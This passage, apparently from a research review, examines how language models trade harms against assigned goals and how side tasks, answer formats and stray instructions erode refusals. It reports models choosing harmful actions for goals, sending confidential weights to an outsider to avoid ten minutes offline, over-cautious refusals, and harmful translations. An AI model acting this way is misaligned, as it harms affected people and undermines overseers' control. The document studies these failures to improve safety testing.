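The formula with both scales explains over half of the variation, even though it has only three adjustable numbers and the comparisons behind the scales never set a goal against a harm. It does almost as well (.544 and .557) on a goal or a harm that was left out of the fitting. The rise to .810 suggests that adding works well but that the two scales leave something out. A goal's score on its scale, which comes from comparing its loss with the loss of other goals, only roughly predicts how much weight the model gives that goal against a harm.

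### What a limit would look like

In a hypothetical conflict with a margin of −2, the model picks the harmful option 12% of the time. Replacing the goal with a more important one that adds 3 raises the margin to 1 and the rate to 73%. If the model treated the harm as a limit, the margins for that harm would stay firmly on the side of refusal whatever the goal, from the weekly report to the hundred deaths.

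Jaipersaud and Creager looked for limits of this kind. People sometimes hold protected values, such as refusing to exchange a life for any sum of money, and safety training against deception or coercion might produce something similar in models. If it had, adjusting for category would have improved the predictions a lot, but the adjustment raised R² only from .558 to .590. This is evidence against protection for whole categories, though models could still treat one particular harm as a limit. Adding an interaction between goals and harms to their separate effects raised R² from .810 to .888, so a goal's influence depends partly on which harm it is paired with.

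A trade-off can also look like a limit when the margin is very low. Adding 3 to a margin of −9 raises the chance of the harmful option from about 0.01% to 0.25%. A researcher who samples a thousand answers would probably see no harmful ones before the change and two or three after it. They might conclude that the model treats harm as a limit. Reading the margin directly avoids this problem, but only works for models whose internal scores are available.

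The results are also hard to interpret because six of the goals protect people, so refusing also lets someone come to harm. A model that always put avoiding harm first might leak a meeting schedule to save a hundred lives, and many people would want it to. Goals with little at stake are better evidence. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending a company's confidential model weights to an unauthorised outsider. It gave the harmful option an average probability of 84%, which is hard to reconcile with treating that harm as a limit.

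### The same conflict in a different format

The weighing also depends on how the researchers present the conflict. They wrote one-page fictional scenarios for 94 of the 252 conflicts and again asked for a single letter. The new margins followed the line

new margin = −7.53 + 1.10 × old margin

A conflict with a margin of 3, where the model had chosen harm 95% of the time, would fall to a margin of about −4.2, where it would choose harm 1.4% of the time. The conflicts stayed in largely the same order, with a rank correlation of .69. In the additive formula, the fictional detail acted mostly like a reduction in *a*, and the effects of goals and harms changed little.

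Changing how the model had to respond moved it back towards harm. The researchers kept the scenarios and compared a forced label, a free-text description of the next step, and a tool call, in which the model issues a command for a program to carry out:

| Response | Harmful, of all responses | Harmful, of those that chose harm or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Forced label | .375 | .375 |
| Free text | .478 | .521 |
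| Tool call | .738 | .849 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because a forced label rules out other responses, such as asking a manager. In the conflict over the confidential weights, the model almost never picked the harmful letter once it had a scenario to read, yet it sent the weights in all ten free-text answers and all ten tool calls.

Some of the increase may come from how visible the harm and the option to refuse were, rather than from the format. The forced-label question named the harmful action and offered refusal as the alternative. The other two formats left the model to work out from the scenario that sending the file was unauthorised. The free-text question also mentioned refusing as a possibility, while the tool list offered it only as one status for closing the task.

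The letter a model chooses can predict its action very well when the context stays the same. In another test on all 252 conflicts, the model first chose a letter and then made a tool call that either did the harm or declined it. It made the harmful call about 98% of the time after choosing the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after choosing the letter for refusal. The tool call came straight after the choice and offered the same two options, so the test doesn't show that a preference measured with letters will hold in a longer task.

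### Few harmful actions, but few refusals

Jaipersaud and Creager also placed the 94 conflicts in a simulated office mailbox, where the model worked through a series of tool calls. They ran each of three versions 1,880 times. A run counted as resolved if it ended either with the harmful action or with an explicit refusal of it. The harmful-action rate is then a product:

harmful rate = share of runs resolved × harmful share of resolved runs

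| What the model had to work out | Resolved | Harmful, of resolved | Harmful, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: messages open, harmful action named | .768 | .590 | .453 |
| Which action would save the goal | .585 | .434 | .254 |
| The same, after finding the messages | .158 | .176 | .028 |

A harmful rate of .028 doesn't by itself show that a model is cautious. In every 100 runs of that version, about 84 reached no resolution, 13 ended in refusal and 3 in harm. In one unresolved run, the model listed the inbox, opened a single irrelevant message and reported that nothing needed doing. It never discovered the harmful action, so it had no chance to refuse it. Other unresolved runs may reflect good judgement, because the category also includes passing the decision to someone else or taking the harmless alternative that every mailbox contained.

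The harmful share of resolved runs also fell, from .590 to .176, so the model may have become more inclined to refuse. This result is less secure. In the hardest version, 25 of the 94 conflicts had no resolved runs, so its figure comes from a different mix of conflicts. After allowing for their particular choice of goals and harms, the researchers also could not rule out that the drop between neighbouring versions was zero. An automated judge labelled the runs and agreed with one of the authors on 25 of the 30 they compared, but only three of those 30 could be used to check the refusal label.

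### From assigned goals to side tasks

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a single, old model. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models put operational goals ahead of human safety, found large differences between leading models. Many chose harmful options to reach their goals, while others were so cautious that they wouldn't damage inanimate objects. These models could have very different values of a, b and c, and some might have a real limit. Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox instructions also told the model that every person and consequence was synthetic, which may have led it to give harm less weight than it would in ordinary use.

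The structure of the conflict matters even more for side tasks. In this experiment, harm was the only way to achieve the goal, so refusing always meant failing at it. A side task can often be done without fulfilling the harmful request. If Maya asks for her planner in blue and also asks about Saturday, the assistant can use blue and still keep the secret, however important the colour is. The demand that no field stay empty is closer to the experiment, because the assistant can't honestly fill every field and keep the secret.

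An experiment could test whether the result carries over by varying whether the model must answer the harmful request to finish the side task. Researchers would take harmful requests of different severity and side tasks of different importance, place the requests and the tasks on separate Bradley–Terry scales, and test every pairing under both conditions. They would keep the response format fixed and record margins as well as refusals in several current models.

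If models weigh harm against the side task, more important tasks should reduce refusals more in the linked version, and importance should matter little when the model can do the task and still refuse. If trivial tasks reduce refusals as much as important ones, even when the model can do the task and still refuse, weighing is a poor explanation and something else about the added text must be responsible. A model that always put avoiding harm first would refuse in both versions, as long as it still recognised the request as harmful.

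## How can a test show that priorities shifted?

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request sent alone but answers it when a form is attached. The form adds an instruction, but it also makes the message longer, moves the request further from the end and changes the required format of the answer. Any of these changes could explain why the model answered, so a good test adds them one at a time.

### Five versions of one message

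For Maya's planner, a researcher could give the assistant these versions:

| Version | What the assistant receives | Rival explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | The question about Saturday | The assistant would have told her anyway |
| Filler | The question and some gardening notes, as long as the planner and its instruction | Any text of that length has the same effect |
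| Instruction | The question, the planner and the instruction to fill every field | The instruction makes no difference |
| Restatement | The same, with the question repeated at the end | The question got lost among the other text |
| Harmless request | A question about bin collection, in each of the formats above | The assistant has become worse at everything |

If the instruction shifts the assistant's priorities, the assistant should keep the secret in the first two versions and reveal it in the third. It should usually reveal it in the fourth too, because the question was legible all along. If repeating the question restores the refusal, as Takehi and colleagues tested with tools, the question had probably lost influence. But the repeated question also comes after the instruction and may take priority for that reason, so the researcher should check whether the assistant still fills in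 the planner.

Filler and instructions can have very different effects. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the probability that an answer to a hazardous question would begin with "I", as refusals often do. Text describing a role left this probability unchanged, but adding a format instruction cut it from about 0.5 to 0.05. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a condition that only lists tools for the model and one that also tells it to call one.

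Filler used as a control needs to be chosen carefully. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that attaching a blank image made several models refuse more harmless questions on sensitive topics. The image also made the input longer, which might have caused the extra refusals. To test this, they gave one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the same 100 questions with a neutral sentence repeated until it took up about as much of the input as the image. The sentence didn't mention images or attachments, because those words might have had their own effect. With 2,310 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of a word), the model refused 54% of the questions, the same share as without filler. With an image that added 2,306 tokens, it refused 86%.

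Even an instruction with almost no content can change how often a model refuses. When Zhang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to the text of the request, its refusal rate on the harmless questions rose by 10 percentage points. An experiment on side tasks should therefore also include a neutral instruction, such as asking the assistant to read the whole message.

### Choosing the harmless requests

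Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones shows whether a change in behaviour is specific to harmful requests. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models requests that included a web address and recorded whether they fetched the page. When the researchers translated harmful requests from English into Igbo, a Nigerian language, four commercial models fetched the page 73.3% of the time, up from 39.1%. The models fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so they hadn't become more likely to fetch every page. But a rate of 95% has little room to rise, so harmless requests that the models sometimes declined would have been a stronger control.

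Harmless requests that sound sensitive can also show changes that neutral requests don't. In the blank-image experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the image. On harmless requests that sounded sensitive, adding the image raised Claude's refusal rate from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%.

The test must also show that the model can still identify the goal of the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues asked models to summarise the goal of each harmful request in English. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals from English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four languages with less text on the web. If such a model stops refusing in one of those languages, it may have misunderstood the request. A researcher can ask the same question about a request with a side task, preferably in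 a separate run, because asking about the goal might prompt a refusal.

### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests on their own, and researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. If each condition uses different requests, the number they need in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. Detecting a rise to only 7.5% would take about 1,470 requests per condition. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) made a similar calculation for a test in which about 90% of answers were safe, and found that 500 items per condition would detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points.

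Researchers can usually do better by giving the model the same requests in both conditions. Here is a made-up result for 400 requests:

| | Refused with the instruction | Not refused with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused alone** | 350 | 30 |
| **Not refused alone** | 10 | 10 |

The refusal failure rate rises from 20 in 400 to 40 in 400, which is again 5% to 10%. McNemar's test uses only the 40 requests whose outcome changed. If the instruction had no effect, about as many should change in one direction as in the other. The statistic is

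(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

A value this large would occur by chance with a probability of about .002. Comparing only the two totals, without the pairing, would give a statistic of about 7.2 and a probability of .007.

Some of the 40 changes are probably noise. At the rates Larsen found at temperature zero, 20 to 48 of the 400 requests would change label between runs anyway. Random changes should go in both directions about equally, so the imbalance between 30 and 10 is the evidence of a shift. This reasoning fails if something else changes between the two conditions, such as an update to the model. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by collecting all the answers for each comparison in a single job.

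The researchers hope to find no effect in the filler condition. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish this, since a small test can easily miss a real effect. In an equivalence test, researchers decide beforehand how small an effect must be to ignore, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Gringras chose a margin of 2 percentage points when testing a program that let models alternate between reasoning and using tools. The program lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The drop was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent.

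### A harmless answer may not be a refusal

To show that priorities shifted, a test has to count refusals, harmful help and other failures separately, as Jaipersaud and Creager did when they separated refusals from unresolved runs. Many tests only record whether an answer is harmful and treat every other answer as safe. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful help with the other 10. With a side task, it refuses 80, helps with 10 and produces nonsense for 10. The share of harmful answers is still 10%, so these tests would miss the drop in refusals. Counting only refusals would show that failures to refuse doubled from 10% to 20%, but the whole increase is nonsense, which suggests confusion rather than a priority shift.

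Nawal and colleagues checked how often this matters. They gave models harmful requests in English along with web pages translated into other languages, and required answers in the language of the page. GPT-4o first labelled each answer as harmful or not. An automated audit then sorted a sample of the non-harmful answers into refusals, "language deflections" (where the model declined because of the language), and failures to produce a usable answer. The audit also looked for harmful content that GPT-4o had missed.

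The audit covered 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from the four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It classified only 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as language deflections or failures. The other 8.5% appeared at least partly harmful. Some of the failures were generic answers with no practical help, which a model may give deliberately. Leaving these out lowers the 51.5% to 34.5%. In Igbo and Swahili, genuine refusals made up just 17.9% of the same models' audited answers. The share was much higher for the four commercial models, at 77% to 91% depending on the language. People did not check the audit's labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

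In a related experiment, the small models looked safer without refusing more. The researchers translated the requests but kept the pages in English. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in the four languages with less text on the web. Estimated refusals stayed near 25%, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. A side task that makes answers worse could hide a loss of refusals in the same way.

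### Judges that mistake an apology for safety

Researchers rarely read every answer and often rely on a program to label them. Some use safety guards, models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guards by adding a short refusal phrase to harmful responses without changing anything else. They also tried adding neutral sentences to see whether any extra text would have the same effect.

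For five of the guards, these are the shares of 282 harmful responses that changed from "harmful" to "harmless" when at least one of three phrases, or one of three neutral sentences, came first:

| Guard | Refusal phrases | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
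| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard detected only 67.4% of the responses before the researchers added the phrases, so the phrases caused it to miss more than half of the responses it had caught. The likely reason is its training data, which included 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. A model trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. The two Nemotron guards learned from a dataset with more varied safe responses, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help.

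This error can create a false priority shift if a side task changes how answers begin. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 requests, both with and without a form. Without the form, 10 of the harmful answers begin with an apology, and the guard misses 4 of those. With the form, none begin with an apology, and the guard catches all 20. The measured rate of harmful answers rises from 16% to 20%, although the true rate is 20% in both cases. Feng and colleagues tested specialised guards. The general-purpose models that many researchers use as judges may be more or less prone to this error.

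Detecting refusals by keyword can distort a study's findings. Gringras scored 11,622 responses with both a keyword-based refusal detector and a language model judge. Their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Relying on keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In one of them, for DeepSeek V3.2, the keyword detector showed a drop of 14.2 points while the judge showed a rise of 3.6. To catch such errors in a test of side tasks, people would need to label a sample of answers from every condition without knowing which condition each came from.

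### The same items in two formats

A required answer format is especially hard to test, because it often changes the scoring too. Gringras gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each model answered every item directly and also through a program that combined several answers, which made 4,400 responses. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, with differences calculated before rounding:

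| What the items test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattering the user's opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores on the three safety measures by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least likely to flatter users in the multiple-choice format, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely to do so in the open-ended format.

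These differences don't show that the format changed the models' underlying safety. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. The comparison also included no requests for harmful help. The control consisted of only 10 questions about AI, and the 95% interval for their difference ran from −16 to +15 points, which is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect.

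The main part of the study, with 60,112 scored responses from six models, shows how a test can change the question by accident. One program split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and then combined the results. This lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points. However, splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options from the parts. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing. Researchers who test side tasks should save the exact text that reaches the model, so they can confirm that the harmful request is the same in every condition. When the side task is an answer format, they also need one scoring rule for both formats, such as whether the response declines to help.

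## Does adding a harmless instruction make refusal less likely?

The most direct test adds an instruction unrelated to the harmful request. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that neutral instructions made models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often.

The abstract reports that refusals became less likely, but not by how much. Its description would fit a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% or from 95% to 20%. It also doesn't describe the added instructions or mention a control for length, and the only model it names is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

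### Steering a model back to refusal

The same researchers subtracted average activations in Qwen3-1.7B, as is done to calculate the refusal direction, to find directions related to refusal, harm and instructions. Several directions span a subspace, as two arrows span a plane. The subspaces contained some shared and some separate information about harm and instructions, and this varied between layers.

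They then tried to restore refusal by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. When the prompt included a neutral instruction, a vector computed from prompts without that instruction was not enough to restore refusal. Vectors related to instructions, but not to refusal, did restore it.

The first result makes sense if the extra instruction changes which direction separates refused prompts from answered ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction for plain requests was (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that with the instruction added, refused prompts average (1, 6) and answered prompts average (4, 2). The difference is (−3, 4), and dividing it by its length gives a new direction of (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the old one. A harmful request at (4, 2) scores −0.8 along the new direction, while the refused average scores 4.2. Pushing the request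 5 units along the old direction moves it to (8, 5) but leaves its score at −0.8. In a real model the two directions would probably overlap, so a push along the old one might help a little.

The second result is harder to interpret. The instruction vectors may have undone the shift, returning the activations to a region where the model refuses as usual. Or a large enough push in any of many directions might disturb the model into refusing. The researchers could test this with random vectors of the same size. Joad and colleagues produced refusals by steering along four distinct directions, so we can infer little about what a vector represents from the fact that it causes refusals. It would also help to know whether the steered model began refusing harmless requests.

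*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a test that could narrow this down. Steering a model along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction made it refuse harmless instructions. But the two directions had opposite effects when the model was asked whether the prompt could cause harm, with the agreeable answer "Certainly" meaning yes. Running this test on Qwen3-1.7B could show whether the instruction vectors make a request seem more harmful to the model or only make the model more likely to decline.

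*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) seems to point the other way, because it reports that the direction for refusing harmful requests is much the same across tasks. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But removal tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, not whether it is sufficient, which is what steering tests. Adding the direction may not produce a refusal if something else that refusal depends on is missing.

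*Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It reports that conflicts make these models' safety-related and functional representations shift and overlap.

These findings matter for any safeguard that developers calibrate on plain requests. Suppose a monitor flags activations that score above 3.9 on the old refusal direction, halfway between the earlier averages of 6.4 for refused prompts and 1.4 for answered ones. With the extra instruction, both groups in the example average 4.4, so the monitor would flag typical requests of both kinds. Developers would need to calibrate on requests with and without extra instructions, then test on instructions they hadn't used in calibration. The steering evidence comes from one small model, so larger models may need a different remedy.

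### When the harm is in the user's text

Sometimes the user gives only a harmless instruction, and the harm is in the text they supply with it. For example, Maya might find Dana's party notes in Portuguese and ask the assistant to translate them. An accurate translation would let her learn what is happening on Saturday without asking about it.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on this kind of input. They used a model without safety restrictions to write harmful texts and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, in ten categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. They paired every text with nine harmless tasks, which gave 12,213 responses per model, and used the same classifier to label the responses. These are the shares it labelled harmful, averaged over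 the models:

| Task | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2% |
| Summary | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 35.2% |
| Story writing | 32.5% |
| Polishing | 31.9% |
| Extending the text | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | 14.5% |
| Writing in a given style | 9.5% |
| Writing on the text's topic | 7.1% |

Averaged over tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate at 44.8%, followed closely by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Vicuna. Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.9% and GPT-5.2 reached 35.5%, both well above the older GPT-4 Turbo at 21.7%. The lowest rates were for Gemma (11.8%), Llama 2 (8.7%) and Llama 3 (4.3%). Newer models were therefore not necessarily more cautious, although developers may have changed their minds about which texts a model should process.

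These figures reflect whether a classifier flagged the response as harmful, not whether the model refused. A model asked to write posts on a text's topic can write something innocuous, which counts as harmless even though the model didn't refuse. A faithful translation of a flagged text will usually be flagged too. The classifier agreed with human labels on only about 81% of a sample of 600 responses. Chu and colleagues' main experiment shows how often models process harmful material, but not how much the harmless task lowered refusals, because they didn't also ask for the same content directly.

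Chu and colleagues investigated possible causes with 94 hateful texts and six of the older models, this time labelling the responses by hand. In one comparison, models wrote posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied text alone or both the text and their own knowledge. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the text raised its rate of harmful responses by 31.9 percentage points. Chu and colleagues conclude that models check the user's material less closely than what they learned in pretraining. However, the restriction also leaves a model with less harmless material to write from, which could explain some of the increase.

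Asking for a safety check before the translation had the largest effect. Five of the six models then gave harmful responses less than 5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. In more than 93.5% of cases, models either flagged a text and refused the task or didn't flag it and completed the task. Telling models to skip the check usually changed little, which suggests most weren't doing one by default. Chu and colleagues call the models "unwitting accomplices" that can recognise harm but don't always check for it.

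The experiment fits that account, but it also fits a shift in priorities. Asking for a safety check tells the model that the user wants safety, so a model might have recognised the harm all along and acted on it only when told to. The texts also didn't include harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly reject. In a different setting, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a safety reminder made three models' responses safer, but its effect on refusals of harmless but sensitive questions varied by model.

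With the total length fixed, four of the six models gave fewer harmful responses when harmful text made up more of the passage. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses also fell by 30 points when a passage contained five different hateful texts instead of five copies of one. External filters caught nearly all the harmful texts when each was presented alone, but they also missed many more when the texts were surrounded by ordinary text. Checking long inputs in sections let them catch many of the texts they had missed.

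### When finishing the task is legitimate

Chu and colleagues hold models to the standard of a conscientious professional. They cite the ethics code of an international translators' association, which requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the case of an American convicted of supporting Al Qaeda, whose conduct included translating extremist texts.

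Other people have good reasons to translate such texts. A content moderator may need to read a threat in another language before deciding whether to remove it, and a court may need it translated as evidence. A propagandist looking for a new audience could send the model the same request. A moderation company that sets up the assistant can state the purpose in the system message, but the purpose may not be clear from the user's message alone.

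It helps to ask what the response adds to what the user already has. A short summary in the original language usually adds little. Translating weapon instructions makes them usable by people who couldn't read them, and extending them creates new harmful material. Translating a threat for a moderator also provides new information, but the moderator needs it to prevent harm.

Chu and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that over-refusal doesn't occur in their study because the texts are severe violations that shouldn't appear even in an educational context. One category contains statements of intent to self-harm, and a parent who receives such a message in a language they can't read needs to understand it urgently. The models gave harmful responses most often for graphic violence (4.8 of the nine tasks on average) and least often for hate (0.9). News reports and novels contain plenty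 of graphic violence, so some of that gap may reflect reasonable judgements about what people need. The totals don't separate out the cases where a model should have refused, and only those can count as safety failures.

### Instructions that nobody meant to give

A text may also contain instructions by accident. If Maya asks for a translation of an email that includes the note "put this in a table", the assistant should translate the note, not make a table. Hwang, Kim and colleagues note in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* that models can confuse such input with their instructions even when the prompt explicitly distinguishes the two.

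*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test of whether models ignore stray instructions while doing a task. Each item has one real task and a reference text containing three stray instructions, such as editing notes or remnants of a software menu. GPT-4o judges whether the model did the task, ignored each stray instruction and kept the right format. The model passes only if it meets all five criteria.

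Among Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first, the average score fell from 65.97 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6 for the 235-billion-parameter one. The strict scoring magnifies the difference. If stray instructions were the only cause of failure, and each caused failures independently, the chance of failure from any single instruction would be about 13% for the small model (since (1 − 0.13)³ ≈ 0.66) and 28% for the large one.

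DistractionIF measures how often models follow stray instructions, not how often they refuse. It uses ordinary tasks such as translation and data extraction, where following a stray instruction might produce an unwanted table but not harmful help. The result is relevant because a model that readily treats text as an instruction might also be easier to divert with a side task. No experiment has yet shown that the same models have both weaknesses.

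Reasoning didn't consistently help. It lowered scores in dense Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters, which use all of them for every word. It raised scores in three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this design from the effect of model size.

They explain the fall in scores with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For each model they calculated

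margin = perplexity of a distracted answer ÷ perplexity of a correct answer

A high margin means the model assigns a much lower probability to the distracted answer than to the correct one. The margin fell from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the 32-billion-parameter one. But the distracted answers all came from the largest Qwen3 model, while the correct ones came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models may write more like the largest one, which would reduce the margin regardless of what the answers contained.

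Reinforcement learning gives another reason for doubt. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its average score across the three prompt layouts rose from 59.1 to 69.3, above the smallest model's 65.97, but its margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. A model can therefore resist stray instructions well even with a small margin. Training on only one layout improved scores on all three, and scores on two general instruction-following tests rose slightly.

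### The instruction, its length or its form

Length alone is a poor explanation. When Chu and colleagues lengthened the input by repeating the same harmful text, four of the six models gave slightly fewer harmful translations, mostly because the repetition confused them. The other two, Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave more, by up to 7.8 and 21.1 points, but only near the maximum length they could process. A neutral instruction of a sentence or two is far shorter than that. Epifantsev and colleagues also found a contrast between a format instruction and a role description, which is further evidence against length as the explanation. Moving the format instruction to another part of the prompt made little difference.

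The evidence that unfamiliar form makes refusal less likely is indirect. Chu and colleagues read 500 entries from a large public dataset of human preferences used to train models, and found none that resembled translating a harmful text. If the sample was random, such entries probably make up less than 0.6% of the dataset. Models trained on similar data would have had little training in refusing in this situation, although companies' own training data may differ. The DistractionIF training also shows that a model can improve with fairly few relevant examples.

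The instruction itself therefore probably matters more than its length. It could lower refusal because it competes with safety or because safety training rarely paired harmful requests with such instructions. To help separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune an open model to refuse harmful requests accompanied by some neutral instructions, then test it with those and with others of equal length. If refusal recovered only for the instructions used in fine-tuning, unfamiliarity would explain much of the original drop. If those instructions still lowered refusal, unfamiliarity couldn't be the whole explanation.

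## Can a required answer format displace a refusal?

Suppose Maya's planner is an online form, and the assistant must choose "party", "dinner", "work" or "free" from a menu for Saturday evening. If it picks "party", it may have prioritised completing the form over keeping Dana's secret, or it may have had no way to decline.

Tests of dangerous knowledge raise the same problem. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced several thousand four-option questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The usual scoring method counts whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal can't register even if the model would have written one. Li and colleagues designed the test to measure what a model knows, and they say a low score suggests that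 a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score doesn't make it unsafe.

### The same questions with and without a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues tested how the format affects refusals on 3,668 of these questions. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the options, and reworded 830 of them so that they made sense without them. They gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For the open-ended version, they sampled ten answers per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice version, they asked for a letter and recorded the most probable first token in the model's whole vocabulary. Anything except A, B, C or D counted as a refusal, so the model could refuse in this version too.

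On open-ended questions, Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 answers (about 10%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (about 1.3%), so the letter format had little room to raise the overall refusal failure rate. But Llama almost never refused in the letter format, even on questions it had refused at least six times out of ten when they were open-ended. It also picked the correct letter for those questions about as often as for questions it never refused, so ignorance doesn't explain its refusals.

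The two versions differ in their options, wording, instructions and scoring, and any of these could matter. Gringras's comparison of formats had a similar weakness. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which every prompt contained the question and its four options, and only the instructions varied. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly when choosing a letter. They measured the probability that an answer began with "I" as a proxy for refusal.

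| Instructions added to the question and options | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|
| None | about .5 |
| A role sentence, presenting the item as multiple-choice | .34 to .52 |
| The role sentence and a demand for a bare letter | about .05 |

Demanding a letter also raised the probability of the correct letter to about .75. Three wordings gave similar results, and Qwen behaved the same way on a smaller set of 40 questions. Llama was therefore still quite likely to refuse when it was only shown the options, and the demand for a bare letter removed most of the refusals.

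Beginning with "I" is a good but imperfect proxy for refusal. "I" began 99.5% of Llama's open-ended refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. Because refusals were fairly rare, only about 87% of the answers beginning with "I" were refusals.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Epifantsev and colleagues used a technique called the tuned lens to see when the model settles on a letter or a refusal. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to earlier layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable because layers can represent the same information differently. In more than half of the layers of two of the models they examined, it often just predicted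 the token the model had last read.

The tuned lens adds a translator for each layer:

translated activation = A·h + b

Here h is the layer's activation, A is a table of weights and b is a list of numbers to add. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A and b so that the probabilities decoded from the translated activation match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

A model's last layer might store the score for the answer "B" first and the score for "I" second, while an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. If the earlier layer's activation is (1, 3), the logit lens would assign 1 to "B" and 3 to "I", and predict a refusal. A translator that swaps the numbers gives (3, 1), which makes the probability of "B" 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about .88.

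A lens could match the final answer by relying on information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions that most influenced the lens and removing them from the model's activations. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's own output.

In Llama's multiple-choice answers, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, whether or not Llama usually refused the open-ended version of the question. The probability of "I" stayed near zero throughout. In open-ended answers, the probability of "I" rose gradually from layer 11 to about layer 25, and rose higher for questions that Llama usually refused. Qwen showed the same contrast in later layers, with the letter appearing at layers 22 to 25 and the refusal building from layer 16 to 35.

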